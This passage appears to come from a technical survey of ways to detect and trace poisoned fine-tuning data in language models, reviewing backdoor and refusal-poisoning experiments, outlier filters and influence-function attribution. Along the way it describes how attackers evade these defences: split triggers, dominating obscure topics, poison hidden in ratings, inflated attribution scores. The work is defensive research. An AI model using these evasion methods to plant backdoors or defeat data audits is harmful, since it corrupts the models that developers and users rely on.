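Spectral signatures fail when clean data varies more in some other direction than in the one that separates it from the poison. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) showed this with images from CIFAR-10. A backdoor began to work with about 64 poisoned images in a category of 5,000, but spectral signatures failed to remove the poison until there were more than 256. Between those numbers, the filter removed clean images instead, and the backdoor worked more often than with no filter.

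SPECTRE corrects for the clean data's own variation in three steps:

1. It projects the activations onto a small number of dimensions.
2. It estimates the mean and covariance of the clean data with a robust estimator, a procedure designed so that a small share of bad examples can't shift the result much. It then whitens the data, which means rescaling it so that clean examples vary equally in every direction.
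3. It scores each whitened example and removes those with the highest scores.

In the ten-prompt pool, whitening with the clean prompts' statistics shrinks the horizontal differences by a factor of nearly four and slightly stretches the vertical ones. Vertical becomes the top direction, and the poisoned prompts score 21, while no clean prompt scores above 1.4.

The robust estimate is essential. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) gives a case where poisoned examples lie near the centre of the clean data along the direction that a simpler filter checks. The filter then removes only clean examples, which raises the poisoned share of the remaining data. Whitening with an ordinary covariance estimate fails in a similar way.

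After whitening, one could score an example by its overall distance from the centre or by its projection on the single top direction. Distance works better when the poison spreads over many directions, and projection when it lies along one. Hayase and colleagues use a score between the two. If $\tilde h_i$ is the whitened example and $\tilde\Sigma$ the covariance of all the whitened data, the score is

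$$\tau_i = \frac{\tilde h_i^\top Q\,\tilde h_i}{\operatorname{Tr}(Q)}, \qquad Q=\exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma-I)}{\|\tilde\Sigma\|_2-1}\right).$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives overall distance, and a very large $\alpha$ gives the projection. With $\alpha = 4$, SPECTRE left none of 500 poisoned images in the training data in one attack, 30 of 250 in a second and 5 of about 62 in a third. The projection alone left 118, 97 and 5 in the same attacks.

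SPECTRE needs less separation than spectral signatures, but it still needs the poison to be a minority that differs consistently from the clean data. It also needs a lot of data, because the number of examples required for a reliable robust covariance estimate grows with the square of the number of dimensions. The networks in these tests had 4,096-dimensional activations, so Hayase and colleagues had to reduce the dimensions first, and they found that even 60 could be too many. Their guarantee also assumes that clean activations follow a bell-shaped distribution, which is more plausible for pictures of deer than for a pool that mixes tax questions, love poems and error logs. Such a pool also has no category labels to divide it by.

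### Examples with high loss

Training loss takes much less extra computation, because it is a single number that the training program already calculates. A high loss means that the model assigns the response a low probability given the prompt, which can be a sign of a wrong answer.

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, tested this on the kind of data users might submit. They wanted a model to treat any text mentioning a chosen phrase, such as "James Bond", as positive. To make the poisoned examples, they searched existing datasets for strongly negative texts, replaced names in them with the phrase and labelled the results positive. They added 100 such examples to about 5,000 clean ones and trained a model with 3 billion parameters. On tasks it had not trained on, the model misclassified 92.8% of negative texts containing the phrase.

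The filter ranked examples by their loss under a model trained on the poisoned data for two epochs, or passes through the data. Removing the 6.3% of the training set with the highest loss eliminated half the poisoned examples, but roughly five in six of the removed examples were clean. A model retrained on the remaining data misclassified 35.2% of the test texts, and its accuracy on ordinary data fell by 3.0%.

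These figures depend heavily on when the defender measures the loss:

| Model that measures the loss | Share of the data removed to catch half the poison |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 22.4% |
| After 2 epochs | 6.3% |
| After 6 epochs | 53.2% |

Before fine-tuning, many clean examples have a high loss too. After six epochs the model has learned the poison, and the filter does slightly worse than removing examples at random. Filtering after two epochs worked well for this model and this attack, but a company without known poison to test on couldn't tell when filtering would work best. Stopping training after two epochs lowered the misclassification rate further, to 21.4%, though accuracy was 4.5% lower than after the full ten epochs.

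In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) later tested loss filtering against poison that teaches a model to refuse harmless questions about a chosen group, such as men or supporters of a political party. They fine-tuned Llama-7B on 10,000 examples, 1% of them poisoned, and then removed the half with the highest loss. This eliminated 48% of the poison, no better than chance.

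Al Mamun and colleagues suggest that the model could already refuse requests, so its loss on refusals was never very high. That is plausible, but they measured the loss after six epochs, when Wan and colleagues' filter was also no better than chance. Al Mamun and colleagues' result therefore doesn't show what the filter would have caught after two epochs. If their explanation is right, an earlier measurement would also have failed.

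A stronger reason to doubt this filter for chat data is that the model wrote the response itself, so the loss is usually low. Wan and colleagues' poison had a high loss because the attacker supplied the wrong answers. In the coin-flip attack, where the false answer comes up about half the time, the choice between the two answers adds only $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.69$ to the loss of the whole response. Over a response of 20 tokens, that is about 0.03 per token, far too little to notice.

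### The shape of a gradient

A gradient contains much more information than a loss, because it describes how an example would change every weight in part of the model. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines how that change is distributed. It scores each example without comparing it with others, and uses the pool only to choose the threshold.

For each example, GradSentry computes the gradient for the model's final weight matrix, which turns the last layer's activations into a score for every possible next token. This gradient is a sum with one term for each token that counts towards the loss:

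$$G=\sum_t (p_t-e_{y_t})\,h_t^\top,$$

where $h_t$ is the activations at position $t$, $p_t$ the predicted probabilities and $e_{y_t}$ a vector marking the correct token. To save time, GradSentry keeps only an eighth of the rows and an eighth of the columns. It then finds the 16 largest singular values, which show how strongly the gradient acts in its main directions, and divides them by their sum to get shares $p_1,\dots,p_{16}$. The score is their normalised entropy:

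$$\bar H=-\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16}p_j\log p_j.$$

A gradient's score is near 0 if it is concentrated in one direction and 1 if it is spread evenly over all 16. Zhao and colleagues found that poisoned examples score higher. They argue that the model has to learn both the normal task and the link between trigger and response from a poisoned example, which spreads the gradient over more directions. The threshold is the lowest point between the two peaks in the distribution of scores, or about 0.7 if there are no clear peaks.

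They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on four question-answering datasets with up to 5,000 training examples each, 10% of them poisoned. The triggers were rare tokens such as "cf", a fixed sentence about a 3D film, a combination of words in different parts of the prompt, and a rewrite of the text in the style of the Bible. Every backdoor made the model end its answer with the same invitation to click on a malicious link.

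| Dataset | True positive rate, every trigger | Precision, Bible style | False positive rate with no poison in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 100% | 55% | 10.6% |
| FreebaseQA | 100% | 99.8% | 0.06% |
| CoQA | 100% | 99.4% | 0.06% |
| NQ | 100% | 95% | 0.6% |

After filtering, the attack success rate was zero in all 16 combinations. The Bible-style result is notable because the trigger contains no odd word to find. ONION, which deletes words that raise perplexity, left that backdoor working in 93% to 99% of tests. GradSentry also caught all the poisoned examples at every poisoning rate from 1% to 90%.

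These are the best detection rates on language-model data in this section, but the shared malicious link makes them hard to interpret. A sum of $T$ terms has at most $T$ nonzero singular values, so if only response tokens count towards the loss, a response of $T$ tokens can't score above $\log T/\log 16$. A seven-token answer can therefore reach at most 0.70, while the best thresholds on three of the datasets were about 0.75. Short factual answers often have fewer than eight tokens, and adding an invitation to click on a link makes them longer than that. GradSentry may partly be measuring response length, and Zhao and colleagues did not compare it with a filter that counts tokens. In a chat pool, most clean responses are far longer than eight tokens.

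Zhao and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker, who padded the prompts with ordinary sentences and kept 50% or 70% of the correct answer before the link. GradSentry still caught every poisoned example. But this attacker kept the link, the part most likely to reveal the poison. Zhao and colleagues note that an attacker could instead optimise poisoned text directly for a low score, but they did not test this.

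GradSentry takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example with a model of this size. A million examples would take 6 to 14 hours on one processor, and less time on several.

### Crowdsourced data without a malicious output

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested outlier detectors on poisoned examples that contain no links, false statements or insults. Each prompt asks for a question on a topic, such as matrices, and the response is an ordinary maths question. The attacker wants the trained model to reveal questions that other contributors submitted. After training on 100 poisoned examples and 5,040 clean ones, one model reproduced 8.44% of the other contributors' questions almost word for word, up from 2.38% without poison.

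The researchers tried three detectors designed for text. CVDD learns what normal text looks like and measures how far each example is from it. DATE trains a model on artificial tasks, such as spotting replaced words, and flags text where the model does badly. SIK turns embeddings into features using random partitions of the data, an approach related to isolation forests. Each detector flagged 2% of the examples, so flagging at random would have caught about 2% of the poisoned examples. A language model also judged the quality and safety of each example.

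| Detector | True positive rate, prompts | True positive rate, responses | True positive rate, both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | 0% | 38.8% | 14.3% |
| DATE | 40.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SIK | 0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Language model as judge | not tested | not tested | 4.1% |

CVDD did far better than chance on the responses, with a precision of 36.9%, but still missed most of the poison. DATE caught 40% of the poisoned prompts, but its precision was only 2%. The researchers had removed duplicate texts before running the detectors, and the figures imply that only five distinct poisoned prompts remained, of which DATE caught about two.

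If so, the attacker used each prompt about twenty times. Counting repeated prompts might have exposed the attack, but removing duplicates first destroyed that evidence. Counting would be a weak defence by itself, because honest users also send identical prompts and an attacker could easily vary the wording. But it measures excess similarity, which a search for isolated examples can't find.

An ordinary chatbot user could run a weaker version of this attack by asking the chatbot to write a question and then asking it that question. In the same model, this raised the share of reproduced questions from 2.38% to 3.49%. Furukawa and Oprea did not run the detectors on this version, in which a model writes all the responses.

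### When the poison is no longer the outlier

In a diverse pool, the most unusual examples may be clean examples on rare topics. Zhao and colleagues ran two older detectors on unpoisoned data to measure how many clean examples they discard. On average, CUBE, which clusters activations, discarded 27% and GraCeFul, which clusters gradients, discarded 21%. On WebQA, GraCeFul discarded 48%. Each dataset contains a single kind of task, so a pool of real chats would probably be harder. For example, if only one user asks about repairing church organs, that prompt has no near neighbours, and a filter that drops it removes knowledge the model can't learn from the other prompts.

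Attackers can also make poison harder to detect by splitting the trigger across training examples. Hayase and colleagues tested this with a trigger made of separate pixels. Each poisoned training image contained only one of the pixels, and the attacker showed all of them together at test time. With a single pixel, spectral signatures removed 94% of the poison at a 10% poisoning rate. When the attacker divided the poison between two pixels, the defence missed most of it and the backdoor still worked 91% of the time.

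Spreading poisoned examples across more tasks can make them more effective as well as harder to find. In a second experiment, Wan and colleagues tried to make a model fail at any task when a trigger phrase appeared. They kept the number of poisoned examples at 756 and varied how many tasks contained them. With two poisoned tasks, the trigger lowered performance on new tasks by 10.6 points, little more than the 8.1 points for a clean model. With 36 tasks, it lowered performance by 43 to 46 points. Examples from 36 tasks have less in common than examples from two, so a detector that relies on poisoned examples forming one compact group would probably work less well.

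Poison can also be too common to look unusual. When more than half the data was poisoned, CUBE and GraCeFul scored 50% or less on F1, a measure that combines precision and the true positive rate. No outside user could supply half of a large chat pool, but one could much more easily supply half of the prompts on an obscure topic. If a company sorts its pool by topic before looking for outliers, as methods designed for labelled images would require, the attacker's prompts could be the normal ones for that topic.

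Poisoned examples with correct labels are harder to detect than mislabelled ones, but an attacker needs more of them. Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, point out that a mismatch between prompt and response helps both human inspectors and statistical detectors. They poisoned about 5% of one category when the labels were correct, but only 0.2% to 0.5% when they were wrong. In Wan and colleagues' experiments, 100 correctly labelled examples produced a misclassification rate of 55.6%, compared with 92.8% with wrong labels, and even 400 correctly labelled examples reached only 77.6%.

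The coin-flip attack avoids much of this disadvantage because the wrong signal is in the rating. A detector could include the rating and look for upvotes that are unusual for that kind of response, but all the language-model tests above used supervised fine-tuning data, which has no ratings.

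## Tracing bad behaviour back to training prompts

Data attribution starts with something bad the model has done and ranks the training examples by how much each contributed to it. Unlike perplexity filters and outlier detectors, which look for unusual examples, it can in principle find poisoned examples that are ordinary text.

Attribution needs a query, which is the output whose causes the investigator wants to find. For example, if a coding assistant begins to write scripts that turn off security certificate checks for websites, the query would be one such script, together with the prompt that led to it. Because it needs a query, attribution is mostly useful for investigation after training. If a backdoor has never been triggered, there is no bad output to trace unless an audit uncovers one. Gradient screening methods such as GradSentry need no query, but they don't link a training example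 to any particular behaviour.

### The influence formula

An influence function estimates how the query would change if one training example counted slightly more. For a training example $z$ and a query $q$, the score is

$$I(z) = g_q^\top H^{-1} g_z,$$

where $g_z$ is the gradient of the loss on the training example, $g_q$ is the gradient of the loss on the bad output, and $H$ is the Hessian, a matrix that records how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. A positive score means that more weight on $z$ would make the bad output more likely. Some papers put a minus sign in front, because they measure the change in the query's loss instead of its probability.

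The formula follows from the average gradient being zero at the end of training, which means the weights sit at the bottom of a valley in the loss. Giving $z$ a small extra weight $\varepsilon$ in the training loss tilts the valley and moves the bottom by $-\varepsilon H^{-1} g_z$. It moves further in directions where the valley is flatter. Multiplying this movement by $g_q$ gives the change in the loss on the bad output.

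A model with two weights shows why the Hessian matters. Let the query gradient be $(2, 1)$, and let the curvature be 4 for the first weight and 0.5 for the second, with no interaction between them. Multiplying by the inverse Hessian divides the gradient's first component by 4 and its second by 0.5.

| Training example | Gradient | Dot product with query | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | 6 | 2 × 3/4 = 1.5 |
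| B | (0.5, 2) | 3 | 2 × 0.5/4 + 1 × 2/0.5 = 4.25 |
| C | (1, −1) | 1 | 2 × 1/4 − 1 × 1/0.5 = −1.5 |

Example A has the largest dot product with the query, but it affects only the first weight, which the rest of the data constrains tightly. B mostly affects the second weight, which is only loosely constrained, so B has the largest influence. C makes the bad output less likely, even though its dot product with the query is positive.

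In a training set of 1,000 examples, each has a weight of 1/1,000, so removing B would lower the log-probability of the bad output by 0.00425. That makes the output about 0.4% less likely, which nobody would notice. If the effects added up, removing 250 examples like B would cut the output's probability to about a third of its original value. An investigator therefore usually has to find a large share of the poisoned examples.

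### Approximations for large models

The Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights has about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries, so it is far too large to store, let alone invert. Practical methods either approximate it or leave it out.

EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) treats each layer separately. It assumes that the activations entering a layer are independent of the gradients coming back through it, which lets it replace the layer's part of the Hessian with a product of two smaller matrices. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, each of these has 17 million entries, while the full matrix has 280 trillion. *IF-Guide* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) states that the method scales to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

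DataInf is for models fine-tuned with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The exact formula averages the Hessians of all the examples and inverts the result. DataInf inverts each example's Hessian first and then averages the inverses, which is much easier to compute but gives a different answer. For the numbers 1 and 4, the inverse of the average is 0.4 and the average of the inverses is 0.625.

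Gradient similarity drops the Hessian and compares $g_q$ with $g_z$ by dot product or cosine. It would rank A first in the example above. LESS, a popular version, takes the cosine between LoRA gradients at several points during training.

Representation similarity compares the activations that the query and the training example produce in the model's last layer, at the last token. It uses no gradients, so it takes little more compute than running the model once on each example. But it measures only whether the model represents two texts similarly, and an example can resemble the bad output without having caused it.

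### Poor results on fine-tuned chat models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested whether influence functions could find harmful examples in a fine-tuning set. They mixed 20 harmful requests with compliant answers into different numbers of harmless instructions, then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B with LoRA. With 20 harmful examples among 250, both models went from refusing nearly all new harmful requests to complying with about 90% of them.

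The researchers then used harmful outputs as queries. They measured how often the top-ranked training example was harmful and what share of the 20 harmful examples appeared in the top 20. The ranges below cover three methods: gradient similarity, DataInf and LiSSA, which estimates the effect of the inverse Hessian step by step.

| Model | Harmful share | Harmful example ranked first, influence methods | Harmful example ranked first, representation similarity | Found in top 20, influence methods | Found in top 20, representation similarity |
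|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 50% | 92.5–95.0% | 97.5% | 58.8–65.5% | 97.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 25% | 29.2–52.5% | 97.5% | 24.0–33.8% | 49.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 8% | 0.1–7.3% | 97.7% | 13.4–14.3% | 51.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 50% | 82.5–92.5% | 100% | 42.5–52.1% | 98.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 25% | 7.5–35.0% | 98.3% | 26.9–28.2% | 47.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 8% | 10.0–21.2% | 96.0% | 10.1–10.8% | 16.1% |

When 8% of the training examples were harmful, every influence method did worse on Llama-2-7B than picking examples at random. For one query about insider trading, DataInf ranked a text on recycling paper first, while the other two influence methods ranked an explanation of linear regression first. Representation similarity's top result was instructions for identity theft.

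Li and colleagues report that representation similarity has a nearly perfect identification rate in every setting, but this is true only of the top-ranked example. At 8%, it found about half of the harmful set on Llama-2-7B and a sixth on Mistral-7B. An investigator would quickly learn what kind of example to look for but would still have to find most of the others.

The researchers ran a similar test on backdoors, in which trigger phrases such as "sudo mode" made the model comply with harmful requests. On Llama-2-7B, the influence methods ranked a correct example first in 72% to 73% of cases with one trigger, but only 26% to 43% with five. Representation similarity did so in 100% of cases with either number of triggers.

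The drop is partly due to stricter scoring. An example counted as correct only if it had the same trigger as the query, so poison with a different trigger counted as a mistake, even though an investigator would want to find it. But the one-trigger test was easier than it looks, because the training sets had equal numbers of examples with each trigger and with none. About half of the one-trigger set was therefore poison, far more than a chatbot user could supply.

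### Why influence functions might fail

One of the three explanations Li and colleagues give concerns damping, a small number $\lambda$ that methods add to the Hessian's diagonal to make its inverse stable. They argue that in a large model the damped inverse is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, which would turn the influence formula into gradient similarity. Their results mostly fit this, because LiSSA and gradient similarity scored within about a point of each other in most tests. The largest gap was on Llama-2-7B with 25% harmful data, where LiSSA ranked a harmful example first in 40.8% of cases and gradient similarity in 29.2%. But their proof holds only when the curvature is small compared with $\lambda$. In the two-weight example, a $\lambda$ of 100 would put A first, as the dot product does, while a $\lambda$ of 0.01 would leave B far ahead. The problem may therefore be the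 damping people use rather than the formula.

They also point out that the formula assumes training has reached a minimum of the loss, whereas fine-tuning usually stops before then. When they tracked the methods during training, the influence scores stayed unstable, unlike representation similarity.

Their most basic objection is that changes in weights don't track changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless data and fine-tuning on harmful data moved Llama-2's weights by the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful data broke its refusals. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the influence formula multiplies the movement by the query's gradient, so influence depends on the direction of the movement as well as its length.

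### Tests that favour gradients

Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026) found the opposite ranking of methods in *Influcoder*. They hid 66 toxic examples among 10,000 ordinary chats (0.66%) and used a separate set of toxic examples as queries, with Pythia-1B as the target model. They scored each method by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.007 for a random one.

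| Method | Area under precision-recall curve | Time |
|---|---|---|
| LESS | 0.659 | 80 minutes |
| Gradient similarity | 0.631 | 23 minutes |
| Representation similarity | 0.404 | 4 minutes |
| Keyword search | 0.292 | not given |
| DataInf | 0.152 | 84 minutes |

DataInf did badly here too. LESS, which did best, was not among the methods Li and colleagues tried in 2024. Using many queries instead of one may also have helped the gradient methods, since averaging removes some of the noise. A weakness of both studies is that they counted an example as correct if it was of the right kind, whether or not it had caused the output.

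Keyword search deserves more attention than it usually gets, because an investigator who has a bad output can search the training data for its words. In a second test, Kachler and colleagues looked for the training examples behind specific false facts. Keyword search placed 35% of them in the top 50, compared with 50% for LESS. If an attack planted a claim about an invented animal, searching the pool for the animal's name would be a sensible first step.

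Which training examples an investigator sees can depend on the attribution method. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models and five tasks. Gradient-based rankings agreed little with those based on activations or wording, and the agreement varied by task. A method's good results on one kind of poison are therefore weak evidence that it will work on another.

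### Subtracting what all text has in common

Examples unrelated to the behaviour often get high influence scores. Coalson and colleagues trained Pythia-160M on a billion tokens of web text, used EK-FAC to score each document's influence on a set of toxic outputs, removed the top-scoring documents and retrained. Removing up to 10% of the data reduced toxicity by at most 10%, while removing half reduced it by 33% and made the model noticeably less fluent. The top-scoring documents were full of punctuation and words such as "the", which are common in toxic and non-toxic sentences alike.

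Coalson and colleagues corrected for this by also computing each document's influence on harmless outputs and subtracting it. They scored tokens separately, because averaging over a long document hides a single toxic sentence. Both ideas should suit chat data, where a user can paste a long text around a short instruction. They then used the new scores to train models to avoid the toxic tokens instead of deleting them, and toxicity fell by up to a factor of ten. That reduction reflects both better attribution and a stronger remedy, so it doesn't show how much the attribution improved.

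*Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts with one image that a poisoned classifier gets wrong. It gives the image a random label, blurs, rotates or recolours it, and measures how each training image's influence on it changes. These alterations break the link between the image and the poison, so the influence of poisoned examples falls sharply, while that of clean examples shows no clear pattern. The method flags a training image if its influence falls sharply under nearly all of the alterations.

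They tested this on ResNet-18, a small image classifier, with three attacks on each of two datasets of 50,000 images. The poison made up 0.25% to 1% of the data. After the researchers removed the flagged images and retrained, the attack success rate was below 5% in all six cases. With ordinary EK-FAC scores, it was below 5% in three.

Two of their findings could matter for prompts, although all the tests used images. First, in one attack on CIFAR-10, the method found only 19.4% of the poison, yet removing that part stopped the attack completely. Removing the other 80.6% had no effect. A clean-up can therefore succeed despite a low true positive rate, if the method finds the examples that do the damage. Second, a known poisoned training image was an unreliable query. When the method started from one on CIFAR-10, it found only 8.4% of the poison, and the attack still worked every time after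 retraining. If the same holds for text, a company that finds a poisoned prompt should look for the bad output it causes and trace that output instead.

### Allowing for chance in training

Influence scores can change when a company trains the same model again with the data in a different order. An example that comes late in one run and early in the next may look important in only one of them. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, treat this as a statistical test. At many points during training, they measure how well the gradient of a batch matches the query's gradient, both with and without the suspected example in the batch. The more easily one can tell the two sets of measurements apart, the higher the score:

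$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) - \Phi^{-1}(\beta).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the rates of the two errors, mistaking "with" for "without" and the reverse, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. If both error rates are 50%, the example makes no detectable difference and $\mu$ is 0. If both are 5%, $\mu$ is about 3.3.

LESS averages the measurements, so it can miss an example that matters only occasionally. One poisoned response in the experiment was a wistful story about Joe Biden's childhood, with a few negative remarks about his ideals. LESS gave it a score of 0.04 and did not rank it among the most influential examples. The gradients matched strongly at only some points in training, but that was enough for f-INE to rank it in the top 10%.

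The experiment used Llama-3.1-8B and LIMA, a set of about 1,000 instructions. Panda and colleagues added 50 examples with a negative slant on Biden and 50 on abortion, so each group made up slightly less than 5% of the data. Averaged over three training runs, the top 20% of f-INE's ranking contained more than 60% of the poisoned Biden examples, compared with 44% for LESS and an expected 20% for a random ranking. f-INE's scores also varied 64% less across those runs than those of LESS, relative to their size.

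This attack is closer than most to what a company might face, because the poisoned text is fluent, polite and only mildly slanted. The result is also among the more modest.

### Combining representations with gradients

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), from the group that ran the 2024 tests on chat models, introduced RepT (representation gradient tracing), the method with the best figures. RepT describes each example by two lists of numbers from one layer of the model. The first list is the activations at the last token of the prompt, which summarise the prompt. The second is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at the first token of the response, which shows how the model's internal state would have to change to start that response. RepT joins the two lists and ranks training examples by the cosine similarity between their joined lists and the query's.

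This avoids a bias in ordinary gradients. An example's gradient is an average over its tokens and tends to be larger for short responses, so a dot product can give an example a higher score merely because its response is short.

The researchers fine-tuned three models on 5,000 examples, 5% of them bad. In one test the bad examples were harmful requests with compliant answers. In another, the token "TY" at the start of an ordinary instruction changed the sentiment of the response. The table gives the share of bad examples among the top 250 for Llama-2-7B:

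| Method | Harmful examples | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| RepT | 98.8% | 99.8% |
| LESS | 24.0% | 7.2% |
| DataInf | 2.8% | 6.0% |
| Random order | 5.0% | 5.0% |

RepT also did well at tracing false facts. The researchers mixed 100 wrong answers with 900 clean examples, so that Llama-2-7B learned to give silver's chemical symbol as "Na" instead of "Ag". On average, 94% of RepT's top 100 examples were wrong answers about silver, compared with 39% for the next best method.

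These near-perfect scores probably depend on how alike the poisoned examples were. All the backdoor examples and queries began with the same token. In the harmful-request test, the clean data consisted of everyday instructions, so almost anything that looked harmful was poison. A real training pool also contains harmful requests paired with refusals, which are harder to separate from poison. The 5% poison share is also high. With 250 poisoned examples in a million, about 200 times as many clean examples might resemble the query by chance.

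### When the query looks nothing like its cause

Tracing a behaviour to training examples on a different subject is harder. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) tested this using emergent misalignment, where training a model on insecure code makes it give malicious advice on unrelated matters. The task was to tell 6,000 insecure code examples from 6,000 similar but secure ones, using the model's bad answers to non-programming questions as queries. Wording is of little use because neither group resembles the queries.

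SimpleLoRIF is a form of gradient similarity that uses only the last four blocks of the network and stores a heavily compressed gradient. Its AUROC was 0.865 for a misaligned version of Mistral-Small-24B, but 0.604, not far above chance, for a misaligned Qwen coding model. Gradients can therefore identify training examples that look nothing like the behaviour they cause, but so far not dependably. Half of the examples in these tests were insecure. If bad examples were rare, even a method with an AUROC of 0.865 would rank many clean examples above them.

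Reddy and colleagues then used the method as a filter before training, with a collection of 43,469 known unsafe responses as the queries. This gets round the need to wait for a failure, provided that the company can name the harm in advance. They scored the 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning set, and removed the fifth that best matched the unsafe responses. They then trained small models on the rest and attacked them with GCG:

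| Model | All data | After gradient filter | After filtering by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 37% | 47.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 30% | 39% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 41% | 46% |

The figures are attack success rates. The gradient filter removed nearly 188,000 examples and had a moderate effect, and the models mostly kept their general abilities. The language model in the last column removed the same number of examples by judging how unsafe their content was, which made almost no difference. Nobody had planted poison in Tulu 3, so the experiment measured how data that looks harmless weakens safety training, not how well the filter stops an attacker.

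### What a reviewer would have to read

How much a reviewer must read to find the harmful training examples depends heavily on the ranking method. In the harmful-request test on Llama-2-7B, a reviewer who read the top 250 examples ranked by each method would find about 247 of the 250 harmful ones with RepT, 60 with LESS and 7 with DataInf.

The top 20% of f-INE's ranking is a little over 200 examples and contains about 30 of the 50 slanted ones. One person could read them all in a day. A ranking of the same quality would be far less useful in a large pool. If 250 chats in a million were poisoned, the top 20% would be 200,000 chats, about 150 of them poisoned, and a reviewer would have to read more than 1,300 chats for each poisoned one they found.

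Δ-Influence flags a set of examples instead of ranking them. In its hardest test on CIFAR-100, 125 of 50,000 images were poisoned. It caught all 125 but flagged about 4,300 images in total, a precision of 2.9%. EK-FAC missed a few and flagged roughly 13,000. A company could skip the review and delete everything flagged. When the researchers did this, Δ-Influence's classifiers kept nearly all of their accuracy. Deletion could do more harm to chat data, because a chat on a rare topic may have no substitute, whereas small image sets contain thousands of similar pictures.

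Tracing is more precise when it starts from several bad outputs. On another set of images, with a simple patch as the trigger, Δ-Influence's precision rose from 49% with one misclassified image to 67% with five, and using ten brought hardly any further gain. An investigator who finds one bad output should therefore try to produce a few more before tracing.

### Manipulating the scores

Two papers from 2024 show that people can manipulate influence scores, although neither is about poison hidden in chat data. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) studies a scheme that pays data providers according to how often their examples rank among the most influential. A dishonest provider makes small changes to real examples to raise their scores. One method turns the examples into outliers, which tend to have large gradients and therefore large influence. It needs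 only the model's predictions, not its weights or training data.

The changes multiplied the provider's share of the payments by 1.9 to 6.4. Most of the tests used image classifiers. In the one test on text, which used a very small model trained on Shakespeare, the share rose from 0.35% to 0.92%.

A poisoner instead wants low scores for the examples that do the damage. Wang and colleagues did not test that, and it may be harder, since an example that strongly changes the model should get a high score if the estimate is accurate. An attacker could use their result more directly by submitting harmless examples with inflated scores, which would push the poison further down the list. The attacker would have to guess which query the company will use, but would have a good idea of it after planting the behaviour. This would waste reviewers' time more than it would protect the poison, because the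 company could read further down the list or switch to a method that doesn't use gradients.

*Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) examines a dishonest model trainer who leaves the data unchanged but looks for weights that give similar accuracy and different influence scores. The paper covers data valuation, where the trainer tries to make chosen examples look valuable, and fairness, where distorted scores lead to a less fair model downstream. With simple linear image classifiers, the researchers moved a chosen example to first place in the influence ranking in up to 94% of attempts. In the fairness tests, scaling the weights alone changed the scores without affecting accuracy.

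A chatbot user can't do this, because it requires control of training. It matters more to an outside auditor who relies on a company's own attribution results. Yadav and colleagues also show that two models with nearly the same accuracy can produce very different rankings of which training data mattered. An investigator should therefore compute scores on the model that misbehaved, or at least check that a substitute model gives a similar ranking.

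### Compute cost

Attribution costs far more than perplexity, mainly because most methods need a gradient for every training example. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, the researchers timed several methods on Llama-2-7B:

| Method | After LoRA fine-tuning | After fine-tuning all weights |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 20.1 hours | Out of memory |
| DataInf | 10.3 hours | Out of memory |
| LESS | 0.56 hours | 140 hours |
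| RepT | 0.37 hours | 0.43 hours |

The second column matters more for a company that updates all of its model's weights, as Cursor does with Composer. RepT stays fast because the size of its records depends on the width of one layer, not the number of trained weights.

A company can store these records and reuse them for each new query. RepT needs 14 kilobytes per example on this model, or 14 gigabytes for a million examples. Uncompressed LoRA gradients would take 8 megabytes per example, or 8 terabytes for a million.

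Money is probably not the main obstacle for a large developer. Coalson and colleagues needed 145 hours on one H100, a high-end AI processor, to score a billion tokens with EK-FAC and a model of a billion parameters. Using a smaller stand-in model and other shortcuts cut this to 7.5 hours. Reddy and colleagues processed all of Tulu 3 in about an hour on eight H100s, with a model of 0.6 billion parameters. At that rate, scoring a million new chats a day would be a minor expense. The saving depends on the small model's scores holding for the large one. Filtering with the 0.6-billion-parameter model helped models from three families, but the models in the table above had fewer than 2 billion parameters, and a commercial chatbot probably has far more.

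### Ratings and reinforcement learning

All the language-model experiments above trace behaviour to text that a model learned to imitate in pretraining or supervised fine-tuning. None traces it to users' upvotes or to prompts that a company reused in reinforcement learning, so their detection rates may not apply to the attacks ordinary users can carry out.

The influence formula can easily account for ratings. Under KTO, the gradient for an example is the gradient of the response's log-probability, multiplied by a number whose sign depends on the rating. An upvote and a downvote on the same false answer would therefore get influence scores of opposite sign, as they should. Representation similarity depends only on the text, so it would give both the same score. An investigator using it on rated chats would have to check the ratings separately.

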